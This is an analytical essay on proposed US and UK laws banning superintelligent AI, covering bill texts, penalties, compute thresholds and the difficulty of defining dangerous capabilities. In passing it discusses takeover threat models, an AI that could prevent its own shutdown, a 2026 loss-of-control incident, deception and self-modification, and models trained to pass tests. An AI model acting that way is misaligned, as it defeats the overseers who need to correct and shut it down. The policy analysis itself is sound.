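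The case for acting early depends on the claim that nobody could undo a serious mistake. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this claim to an audience that included several British MPs, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. He saw a serious chance of a Chernobyl-scale disaster, such as coordinated sabotage of power grids or financial systems, and considered it the best realistic outcome if development continued without regulation. In his view, the alternative was that humanity would permanently lose control and have no say in whether it survived.

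Most safety law relies on learning from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators examine the wreckage, and the regulator can ground every aircraft of the same model. Fines, damages and licence withdrawals also depend on a government and courts that can still impose them. None of this would help against a system that could stop people from correcting it, so the law would have to work before anyone built one. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) therefore urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Miotti founded ControlAI, the group behind the British bill.

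Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, also rejects the "pacing" of AI development that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for. Slowing down, he writes, "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". A simple calculation shows when he would be right. Suppose developers around the world build 50 very powerful systems, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing in a way that nobody can reverse. The chance of at least one such failure is:

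1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The result is the same whether they build the systems over five years or fifty. But if researchers used the extra time to cut the risk to 0.1% per system, the total would fall to about 5%. These numbers are invented. The disagreement is about whether more time would make each system safer, and Miotti's claim is too strong unless safety research would achieve nothing during a slowdown.

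Estimates of the risk are personal judgements. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Taken literally, a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people means 800 million expected deaths, and 8 million even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, which is why doubts about the estimates don't trouble supporters of a ban very much. But nobody can check whether the figure is a hundred or a million times too high. A ban may also prevent only a small part of the risk if developers elsewhere carry on.

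The 2026 incidents support part of the argument, because they showed that developers can lose control of a model without noticing. But Hugging Face contained the attack, and the damage seems to have been repairable. The claim that a more capable system might be impossible to stop is based on reasoning, not experience. Supporters can fairly answer that by the time anyone had that experience, it would be too late to act.

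Another reason to favour a ban is that Congress can repeal it if it turns out to be unnecessary, but an extinction would be permanent. A ban could also do irreversible harm, however, if it delays treatments and patients die waiting for them.

Sanders and Casar want their ban to be permanent, but some other supporters would allow a ban to end. An open letter of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. In legal terms, this is a moratorium with very demanding conditions. The letter's signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, to Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser.

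### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill adds a pause on less capable systems, followed by licensing.

The ban would forbid anyone from developing or deploying a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September also covered systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks. On the same day, OpenAI released Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The earlier wording might therefore have banned Astra.

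Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the threshold the EU uses for systemic risk. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by quickly issuing minimal rules, and one who neglected the department could accidentally prolong it. Few government departments fill every post, so a requirement for a full staff, read literally, could extend the pause for years. The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, uses the looser phrase "up and running", though.

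After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, developers would also have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department could therefore refuse a particular system without closing the company.

The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Accounts differ on what would happen to a system with one of these abilities. Casar described a ban on such systems, but Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The press release also says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which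 suggests that a developer could sometimes keep the rest of the system. Ordinary chatbots can already write convincing lies, so the difference would matter a great deal to current developers.

The department would have cabinet rank, take advice from a board of experts, and monitor frontier systems at every stage. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That duty is rather odd, because officials might not be able to destroy a system that could disempower humanity. The power would be useful mainly against a partly trained system.

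Individuals who violated or tried to get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces it to dissolve permanently. Dissolution would also hurt uninvolved employees and customers, so a court might hesitate to order it for a minor breach of the pause.

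The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Republicans control Congress and neither sponsor is a Republican. Trump treats AI as a race with China, and said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Vice President J.D. Vance has sounded more cautious. As Miotti notes, he told AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", but that falls short of supporting a ban. Unless Congress passes the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

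### A pause on data centres

Sanders had already proposed a different kind of pause when he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) on 25 March 2026. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It would restrict an input to development but not training itself, so developers could keep using their existing data centres.

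The definition starts with a single site, or several connected sites, under common ownership or control. The site counts as an AI data centre if it meets either of these tests:

- Someone uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale".
- It can draw more than 20 megawatts of power, and its equipment can either supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cool individual components with liquid.

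Inspectors could check the power test from electrical plans. At 20 kilowatts each, a thousand racks would use the whole 20 megawatts, with nothing left for cooling. But this test isn't limited to AI, so it could cover a liquid-cooled supercomputer that only forecasts the weather. The test based on use is limited to AI, but it would be harder to check because the bill does not define "at scale".

Ending the moratorium would be hard. Congress would have to pass one or more laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, prevented job displacement and shared AI companies' wealth with the public. The laws would also have to let local communities reject new data centres and ensure that the centres created union jobs, received no subsidies, and did not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change. Even then, construction could resume only if one of the laws expressly ended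 the moratorium.

Opponents of AI regulation can normally win by blocking a bill, but under S. 4214 blocking a bill would keep construction frozen. As the list shows, safety is only one of Sanders' aims. A senator who worried about extinction but not about union wages might see the moratorium continue long after Congress had dealt with safety.

The moratorium would probably work slowly as a safety measure, because it would limit the growth of computing power but let developers continue post-training on the chips they already have. The bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws. No country seems to have laws that meet the whole list, so the export ban would apply almost worldwide.

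The bill would let the energy secretary inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance, but it sets no fine. It went to the Senate's commerce committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

### The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote the draft with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Mynet reports that ControlAI also advised on the American bill.

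Sobel seems to have changed little in the draft. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition of superintelligence from the bill he introduced, which matches the draft except that "capabilities" has become "capability". Both versions aim to ban such systems, monitor and restrict their precursors, and seek an international agreement. The offences and penalties below come from the draft, and those in the bill he introduced could differ in detail.

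The British bill relies on criminal offences and has no pause or compute threshold. It binds the Crown, so the ban would cover government projects as well as companies.

| Offence in the draft | State of mind | Maximum for a person | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence, or helping others to | Intention or recklessness | Life in prison | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
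| Deploying or operating it | Intention | Life in prison | The same |
| Automating AI research | Intention | Life in prison | The same |
| Ignoring official precautions | No reasonable excuse | A fine that ministers would set | A fine that ministers would set |
| Hiding or falsifying required information | Intention to conceal | Two years in prison and a fine | A fine |

Under the bill, a person who deliberately worked towards superintelligence could be convicted even if they hoped to cure diseases, followed an industry code, or did the work as an offshoot of other research. Still, prosecutors might find intention hard to prove. The bill defines superintelligence roughly as a system that can neutralise the army and the police, and although several companies openly pursue superintelligence, none claims to want a system that can do that.

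Recklessness may therefore matter more in practice. The prosecution would have to show a substantial risk that the defendant's work could develop superintelligence or help others develop it. It would also have to show that the defendant gave the risk too little thought, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have.

The draft makes the risk much easier to prove. A court would presume a substantial risk if the defendant's work materially improved one of several "precursor skills", such as hacking without human direction. Suppose a company trains a model to answer customers' emails, and tests show that the model has also become much better at breaking into computers. The prosecution would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently, but not that the improvement brought superintelligence any closer.

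The draft does not specify whether a defendant may rebut this presumption. The next subsection, on ignoring official precautions, expressly allows contrary evidence, so a court might conclude that the omission here was deliberate. Parliament would need to settle this because a defendant could face a life sentence.

The presumption also gives a company a reason to keep quiet about an unexpected skill. To counter this, the government would have to create a self-reporting scheme within six months of the bill becoming law. It would cover developers who had taken the prescribed measures and still produced such a skill by accident. How much protection they received would depend on regulations that ministers had yet to write.

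The maximum fine would rise with the size of the company once worldwide turnover passed £180 million, the point at which ten per cent of turnover exceeds £18 million. A developer with a turnover of £10 billion could pay up to £1 billion, plus about £1.4 million for each day the offence continued.

After a conviction, the court would also have to confiscate anything relevant that the offender had used or produced, including model weights, training data, research records and chips. It would then order them destroyed unless investigators needed them. The order would cover copies and backups, but a court can destroy only what the police find, and model weights are easy to copy during a long trial.

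Employees could also be guilty, because the draft treats anyone partly responsible for a company's offence as having committed it. To avoid conviction, an engineer would have to show that they did not intend to take part in the prohibited work, could not reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Judges would consider seniority only when sentencing. This liability might make engineers careful, but it might also drive cautious people out of safety teams at the companies that most need them.

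More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government was exploring future interventions, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, which summarises a Guardian report.

Without government support, the bill has poor prospects. Mondaq notes that private members' bills, which individual legislators introduce, rarely become law and are often used to pressure the government. The bill's second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on 13 November 2026. The government has also resisted milder measures, including a proposed "kill switch" to turn off AI models in an emergency.

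### Slower and narrower alternatives

Some people who take the danger seriously want something less drastic. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit but "a more measured approach" was necessary. He has called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Representative Ro Khanna also wants an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

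Some heads of AI companies would accept a pause if others joined it. According to the findings in S. 4214, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support one if he knew other countries and companies had also paused. Amodei said he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. These promises commit a company to nothing until its rivals agree, but they may still be sincere, because a company that stops alone could lose its lead without making its rivals any safer.

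Companies have also promised to pause voluntarily if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Sanders' office quotes pledges from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and claims that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep its pledge. That claim was too harsh, since OpenAI had held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. Casar objects that voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry".

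In the United States, ControlAI favours a ban on superintelligence without a general pause. Miotti writes that the group's draft, which it has shared with congressional offices from both parties, would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue for defence and competitiveness. This would spare most developers, but regulators would have to be better at recognising superintelligence in advance, because no pause would stop the development of systems just below it.

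The AI Kill Switch Act, which Republicans and Democrats co-sponsored in July 2026, is narrower still. According to Mynet, it would require companies to remain able to shut down their increasingly autonomous systems. A shutdown could limit the damage from another attack like the one on Hugging Face, if the developer noticed it. The requirement would help least against a system that can prevent its own shutdown, which is the case supporters of a ban fear most. Ten House members from both parties have also urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, ExecutiveGov reports.

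### What the bills would mean for the household humanoid's maker

The invented company could probably keep training under the Sanders and Casar bill, because its training run is far too small to trigger the pause and a robot that loads dishwashers does not outperform people in most domains. The precursor characteristics might cause more trouble if they applied to systems of any size. For example, a humanoid that falsely tells a child the biscuits are finished has deceived a human, and one that keeps learning after delivery arguably modifies its own functions.

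If the company instead adapted a frontier model, the pause might apply to its work, because that model would already exceed the threshold. Its engineers might have to wait for the new department's rules or risk prison, even if they only wanted to train the model to fold towels.

S. 4214 would not stop the company from renting a thousand chips in an existing data centre. If the company built its own, the chips would fill 125 eight-chip servers. At roughly 10 kilowatts per server, they would draw 1.25 megawatts, a sixteenth of the bill's 20-megawatt limit. The company would still have to find out whether a thousand chips counted as "at scale". Renting might also become more expensive, since nobody could add capacity while demand kept growing.

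The British bill could affect the company even though its model is small. If the company developed the robot in the UK, it would have to take the precautions the government prescribed for AI developers, though the burden would have to be proportionate to the risk. The precursor skills include independently producing or modifying dangerous technologies, such as robots that can cause physical harm. A humanoid that taught itself to repair other humanoids might have such a skill if those machines posed a substantial risk to public safety.

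The engineers would also need to be careful with overnight experiments. If an AI agent chose and tested new training methods without a person approving each main stage, the company might be automating AI research, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison.

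## Whether a statute can define the capability it restricts

An engineer who could go to prison for building a forbidden system needs to know which systems the law forbids before starting work. Legislators have tried to identify them by the amount of computation used in training, by what the system can do, and by the harm it could cause. Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A definition based on harm describes what people fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets it.

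### Counting operations

Suppose a developer plans a model with 400 billion parameters and wants to train it on 40 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A training run that uses slightly less than 10²⁶ operations falls just under the threshold in the American state laws but is almost ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The developer can calculate this total before renting any chips, and an inspector can later compare it with the data centre's records, without either having to judge how capable the model is.

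But the exact position of the line is arbitrary. With 5% more data, or 42 trillion tokens, the run would reach 1.008 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cross the American threshold. Nobody would expect that extra data to turn a harmless model into a catastrophic one. Speed limits are arbitrary too, and people accept them because drivers can see the sign and the fine is small. An arbitrary line is harder to accept when crossing it can lead to a long prison sentence.

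The household humanoid's control model, at 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, is far below both thresholds. That seems right if legislators want to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks rather than accidents in the home.

### How better methods erode a threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, for example by improving the network's design or choosing better data. A fixed computation threshold therefore covers fewer and fewer of the models that have a given ability. The table shows how the computation needed for an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall under two assumed rates of progress.

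| Time from now | Compute needed if it falls 3-fold a year | Compute needed if it falls 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At the slower rate, a training run below the EU's threshold could produce the ability after a little over two years. At the faster rate, this would take about 15 months, and after three years a run barely larger than the one used to train the humanoid could produce it.

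The real rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. At these rates, the ability in the table would need between 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years, so a legislator could not tell whether the EU's threshold would still cover it.

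The estimate may also be a poor guide to current models. It measures how well models predict text, so it leaves out much of what developers now gain from post-training. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gains it could explain came from replacing an older network design with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the run. If so, small runs have benefited less than large ones, and the prediction for a run as small as the humanoid's is probably too pessimistic.

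A legislature could lower the threshold every year to keep covering the same ability, but the law would then gradually bring in universities and small companies, because chips are also getting cheaper. To cover only the leading developers, the legislature would have to raise the threshold as their training runs grew. It therefore has to decide whether the threshold should track a dangerous ability or the largest companies.

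Thresholds could still give regulators early warning of new abilities. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that developers with the most compute will usually discover a new ability first, because they also benefit from more efficient methods. A regulator watching the largest runs might have a year or two to prepare before developers with less compute could match it. That would help with a danger society can defend against, such as better hacking, but not with one that nobody would survive the first time.

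### Computation that the count misses

The simple rule works best for pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt the same exercise hundreds of times, while the training software uses only some of the attempts to update the model. Producing the discarded attempts also takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a statute has to specify whether to count them. A recital in the EU's AI Act addresses part of the problem by counting fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as well as pre-training.

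Distillation causes more trouble. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of worked answers, and another company trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them:

- Training the small model takes 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
- Writing the answers takes 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

The total is 9.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, even if the law counts the computation used to generate the large model's answers. Yet the small model may have learned some abilities that originally took a hundred times as much computation to produce. The law could also count the large model's own training, but it would then treat every small model trained on the large model's answers as a frontier model, including those that only do a narrow task such as sorting recipes.

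A training threshold doesn't count computation during use. A 1,000-token answer from the large model takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model first reasons for 100,000 tokens, the answer takes about 100 times as much computation and may be much better, but the training figure remains 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on its puzzles with a limited budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. A customer who pays for enough computation can therefore get abilities from a model that its developer never saw in tests that used less.

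### A threshold as a first filter

Most academic supporters of compute thresholds want a more modest use for them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the best way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because regulators can measure it early and developers can't easily avoid it. They think a regulator would need to examine the model itself, rather than rely on compute, to decide which precautions its developer has to take.

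Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that existing thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. If governments use thresholds anyway, she recommends adjusting them over time and combining compute with other measures of risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large developers as companies avoids part of the problem, because better training methods don't reduce a company's research budget as they do the compute needed for a training run. It would still miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model.

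These positions are partly compatible. A mistaken filter does little harm if the only consequence is a report or an extra test. The EU's threshold works roughly like this, because it creates a presumption that the provider can challenge, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria. The Sanders and Casar pause would instead use its threshold of 10²⁵ operations to decide whose work must stop. Mistakes in either direction would then be serious, because work on a harmless weather model might have to wait while engineers could continue distilling a model that breaks into computers.

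### Measuring what a system can do

A definition based on ability addresses the danger more directly than one based on training computation. If lawmakers fear an AI that hacks into power stations, they can forbid systems able to do so, however little computation their training used.

A developer cannot test a model for a forbidden capability before training it. Developers can often predict a model's average error from smaller runs, but they are much worse at predicting particular skills. Testing checkpoints during training helps, though a developer might still discover a forbidden capability only after building the system. According to Reason, the Sanders and Casar bill would forbid possessing a system with certain dangerous traits as well as developing one, so a test that found those traits could reveal that the developer was already breaking the law.

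This might discourage developers from testing. Under ControlAI's draft for the UK, courts would consider whether a developer failed to act on warnings or test results, but a developer that runs no tests has no results to ignore. Courts would also consider whether the developer could have foreseen the risk, which reduces but doesn't remove the advantage of not testing.

Test results also depend heavily on the set-up. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 5% of attempts, each independent of the others. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 50 attempts is:

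1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A statute that applies only if the system "can" break in has to specify how many attempts and which tools the system gets. A regulator who had seen only GPT-6 Astra's unreliable direct control of robot hardware would probably not have expected it to tidy a kitchen when given a library of ready-made skills.

Failing a test is weak evidence that a system lacks an ability, since a better prompt or another tool might bring it out. Some drafters have anticipated this. According to LegisLetter, the testing programme in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would use attacks at least as strong as those people use to get around a model's safeguards in the real world. ControlAI's draft would let inspectors test a system without the developer watching and forbid the developer to keep the questions, which would make it harder to train a model to pass.

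Tests also go out of date quickly. When GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared in November 2023, the best system based on GPT-4 answered about 39% correctly, and experts in the relevant fields scored 65%. In December 2024, OpenAI reported about 88% for o3 on the test's most reliable questions. A law that had defined a dangerous scientific ability by GPQA scores would have needed a new test within about a year. According to Reason, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

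ControlAI's draft would leave the choice of tests to ministers. It treats an improvement in a precursor skill as "material" if someone with expertise in evaluating AI would consider it meaningful on the evidence reasonably available at the time. Regulations could set thresholds, but these would count only as evidence of a material improvement. A court could therefore disregard an outdated test. A developer could also stay below every official threshold and still face prosecution if an expert considered the model's improvement meaningful.

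### The British definition

The British bill defines superintelligence by an outcome. The system must be able to cause serious damage to the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities (quoted in Mondaq, 2026). ControlAI's draft lists those authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

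This definition has the advantage of not depending on how anyone builds the system, so it would still apply if a new training method used a thousandth of the computation. It also does not mention human intelligence, so a court would not have to decide whether a machine was more intelligent than a person. A system that proved famous theorems would be legal if it could not threaten the state. Even a fairly unintelligent program might count as superintelligence if it disabled every police radio.

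The five verbs vary a lot in strength. Neutralising an army is extremely difficult, but ordinary criminals circumvent the police every day. The draft joins the verbs with "or", so circumventing would be enough if it could seriously damage national security. It is also not entirely clear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. Under British rules of interpretation, a plural normally includes the singular, so a court might well decide that one police force was enough. The requirement of serious damage to security would then have to exclude almost everything that Parliament did not mean to ban.

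The definition of an AI system does little to narrow the draft's scope. It covers any system that can adapt its behaviour to inputs or changing conditions in ways its developers did not fully specify, which probably includes a spam filter that learns from its mistakes.

A second problem is that the danger depends on more than the software. If the household humanoid became popular and the invented company controlled a million of them through one model, that model might be able to block roads and police stations across the country. It could not have done so when the company owned ten prototypes, even with the same parameters. On this reading, a lawful model could become a superintelligence because the company sold more robots, and could stop being one because police defences improved.

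Testing the definition directly would mean letting a system try to defeat the police, so a prosecutor would have to rely on expert opinion, simulations and tests of narrower skills. The draft therefore adds the precursor skills, which must include hacking, developing dangerous technologies, acquiring money and persuading people into seriously harmful actions. In each case the system must have the skill "independently", that is, without meaningful human direction of the important steps. A model that writes a convincing fraudulent letter at a criminal's request would probably not qualify, but one that plans and runs the whole fraud might.

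Precursors are easier to test, but testing them raises the same problems as other capability tests. Choosing them also requires knowing how superintelligence would be developed. The draft defines a precursor skill partly as one whose improvement people can reasonably regard as a sign of progress toward superintelligence, and experts disagree about what those signs are.

### "Match or exceed" and "exceeds"

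The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act described the bill's central definition differently on two dates in September 2026. The table also includes Stan's description of the bill as introduced.

| Part of the definition | Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September | Press release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, 23 September | Stan's account of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Matches or exceeds them | Exceeds them | Beats them |
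| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" | Most domains or tasks |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to qualify | Included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government | Able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

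A court would apply the bill's wording and give little weight to the summaries. The Los Angeles Times and Roll Call also describe the introduced version as covering systems that exceed human cognition, so the sponsors appear to have dropped the word "match".

The change would matter most for a system that did most intellectual work about as well as people but no better. The September summary would have banned it, but the later wording would allow it unless it could also disempower humanity. Such a system could still be dangerous, because its owner could run 100,000 copies at once.

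But the difference between matching and exceeding human performance may shrink if "performance" includes speed. A model that writes a legal opinion as well as a lawyer does, in one minute instead of one day, has matched the lawyer in quality and exceeded the lawyer in productivity. If a court counted speed, almost every system that matched people in quality would also exceed them in performance. None of the published descriptions makes clear whether speed counts.

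Proving that a system exceeds people is also difficult. Suppose a group of people averages 70% on a test of 200 questions and the model scores 74%. Even if the human average is exactly right, random variation in which questions the test includes gives the model's score a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the model might be no better than the people. With 2,000 questions the margin would be about two points, and the same four-point lead would be fairly convincing. The prosecution would need such evidence for *most* domains, and would have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

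Which humans a law uses for comparison probably matters more than which verb it uses. If a system beats the average adult in 80 of 100 domains, the typical professional in 40 and the world's best expert in five, it exceeds "human" performance in most domains only if the law means the average adult. Someone also has to draw up the list of domains. If one expert counts mathematics as one domain and another counts algebra, geometry and statistics separately, they could disagree about whether the same system exceeds human performance in more than half.

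The words "can easily be modified" in the 3 September summary could have mattered as much as "match". Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and outsiders can sometimes remove this training cheaply. Under the earlier wording, a developer could not have avoided the ban by using such training to hide an ability. But the developer would have had to predict what other people might do to its model, and there is no agreed measure of "easily".

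The bill by Hawley and Blumenthal also uses "match or exceed" across most domains, according to LegisLetter, but adds the ability to operate autonomously for long periods and possibly to modify itself to escape human control. Its testing programme is meant to help Congress determine whether systems could reach superintelligence, according to the text on Congress.wiki. A vague definition does less harm there because nobody would go to prison if an official misjudged that question.

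### The traits that would matter sooner

In practice, the Sanders and Casar bill's list of precursor characteristics could matter more than its definition of superintelligence. The magazine Reason, which quotes the bill, reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six characteristics. This supports Casar's description of the list as a ban, and makes it hard to read the characteristics merely as warning signs.

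One capability the bill restricts is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI. If that description is correct, the bill would forbid some current systems, whether or not they exceed people at anything else. The sponsors might reply that a model that helps with some experiments hasn't automated "the process" of research. That reading is plausible, but a developer who relied on it would be taking a considerable risk.

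The bill defines a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Read literally, that definition could include the ability to write computer code or understand a textbook. A court would probably use the six listed traits to narrow the phrase, and Congress could ensure this by stating that the list is complete.

Casar has since suggested a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might attract Republicans. The existing bill uses that term once and never defines it, according to Reason, so the shorter bill would need its own definition.

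### What vagueness costs

American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague. The Constitution requires such a law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and to give police and prosecutors enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing provision about crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and then guess how risky it was.

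Deciding what "could lead to" superintelligence involves a similar guess, about a machine that does not exist. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Court in *Johnson* accepted that laws may require juries to judge the risk of what a defendant actually did, and a prosecution under the bill would concern a real system. Requiring intent can also make a vague law fairer by protecting people who break it by accident. The bill offers less of this protection because, according to Reason, its criminal penalties also cover reckless violations.

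British courts can interpret an Act of Parliament narrowly or declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but they can't strike it down. The Convention requires that people be able to foresee, if necessary with legal advice, what would make them criminally liable, but the courts tolerate a fair amount of uncertainty. In *R v Misra* (2004), the Court of Appeal rejected two doctors' argument that gross negligence manslaughter was too uncertain because the jury decides whether the negligence was bad enough to be criminal. The British bill would therefore probably survive a challenge, though judges might read "circumvent" more narrowly than its dictionary meaning.

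Most of the harm from a vague law would come before any trial. A large developer could ask its lawyers for an opinion and continue, while a university group studying how models deceive people might give up the project. People who study dangerous abilities in order to prevent harm may be the first to stop. Developers need to know roughly where the legal line is before they can stay well away from it, even if some supporters of a ban may welcome the deterrent effect. Vague laws also give prosecutors more choice about whom to pursue, which should worry anyone who distrusts the government of the day.

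### Leaving the details to regulations

Legislatures usually address this problem by stating the aim and letting a minister or agency write the details. Drug laws work this way. The US Congress lets the attorney general add substances to the list of controlled drugs, and in *Touby v. United States* (1991) the Supreme Court upheld a power to do so temporarily, even though people could go to prison for making a newly listed drug. An AI agency could similarly publish a list of tests and scores, and replace a test once most models passed it.

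Drugs are easier to list than AI abilities, however, because a chemist can identify a molecule exactly and it doesn't change. An AI agency's first list of abilities might be out of date before the consultation on it had finished.

The EU lets the Commission amend its compute threshold without a new law. In California, a state department recommends changes to the definitions each year, but the legislature has to enact them. California's method is slower but gives elected representatives the final decision.

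ControlAI's draft would leave much to ministers, who would have to list compute as a precursor resource and describe the precursor skills in regulations. They would also prescribe the precautions developers must take, after giving Parliament a statement of the threats they had in mind and the evidence that each precaution would help. They would have to review that statement at least every six months.

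Parliament's control over these regulations would be fairly weak. Unless the draft provides otherwise, they would follow the negative procedure, which normally lets regulations stand unless either House votes to annul them. That rarely happens, and the Commons last did it in 1979. Adding new precursor skills, however, would require a vote in favour.

The draft seems meant to require such a vote for new "accelerants" (research goals such as automated AI research) as well. But the relevant subsection refers to itself instead of to the power it is supposed to control. Read literally, it would let a minister create a new crime with a life sentence under the weaker procedure. British courts can correct obvious drafting mistakes, though the House of Lords warned in *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000) that criminal statutes may call for a strict reading. The draft also mistakenly attaches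 the fine for ignoring official precautions to a subsection that creates no offence. Parliament could easily fix both errors.

In the United States, courts can also reject an agency's definition. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute merely because the statute is ambiguous. If Congress banned systems that exceed people in "most domains" and said nothing more, the new department's list of domains might not bind a court. Congress would do better to expressly authorize the department to define the term, with some guidance on how to do so.

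Frequent changes to the regulations would also burden developers. A company might start a legal training run in January, spend hundreds of millions of dollars, and find in June that new regulations prohibited the resulting model. The law could not fairly punish the earlier training, but if it banned possession, the company might have to delete the model. A grace period would help, but it would also let the model exist for longer.

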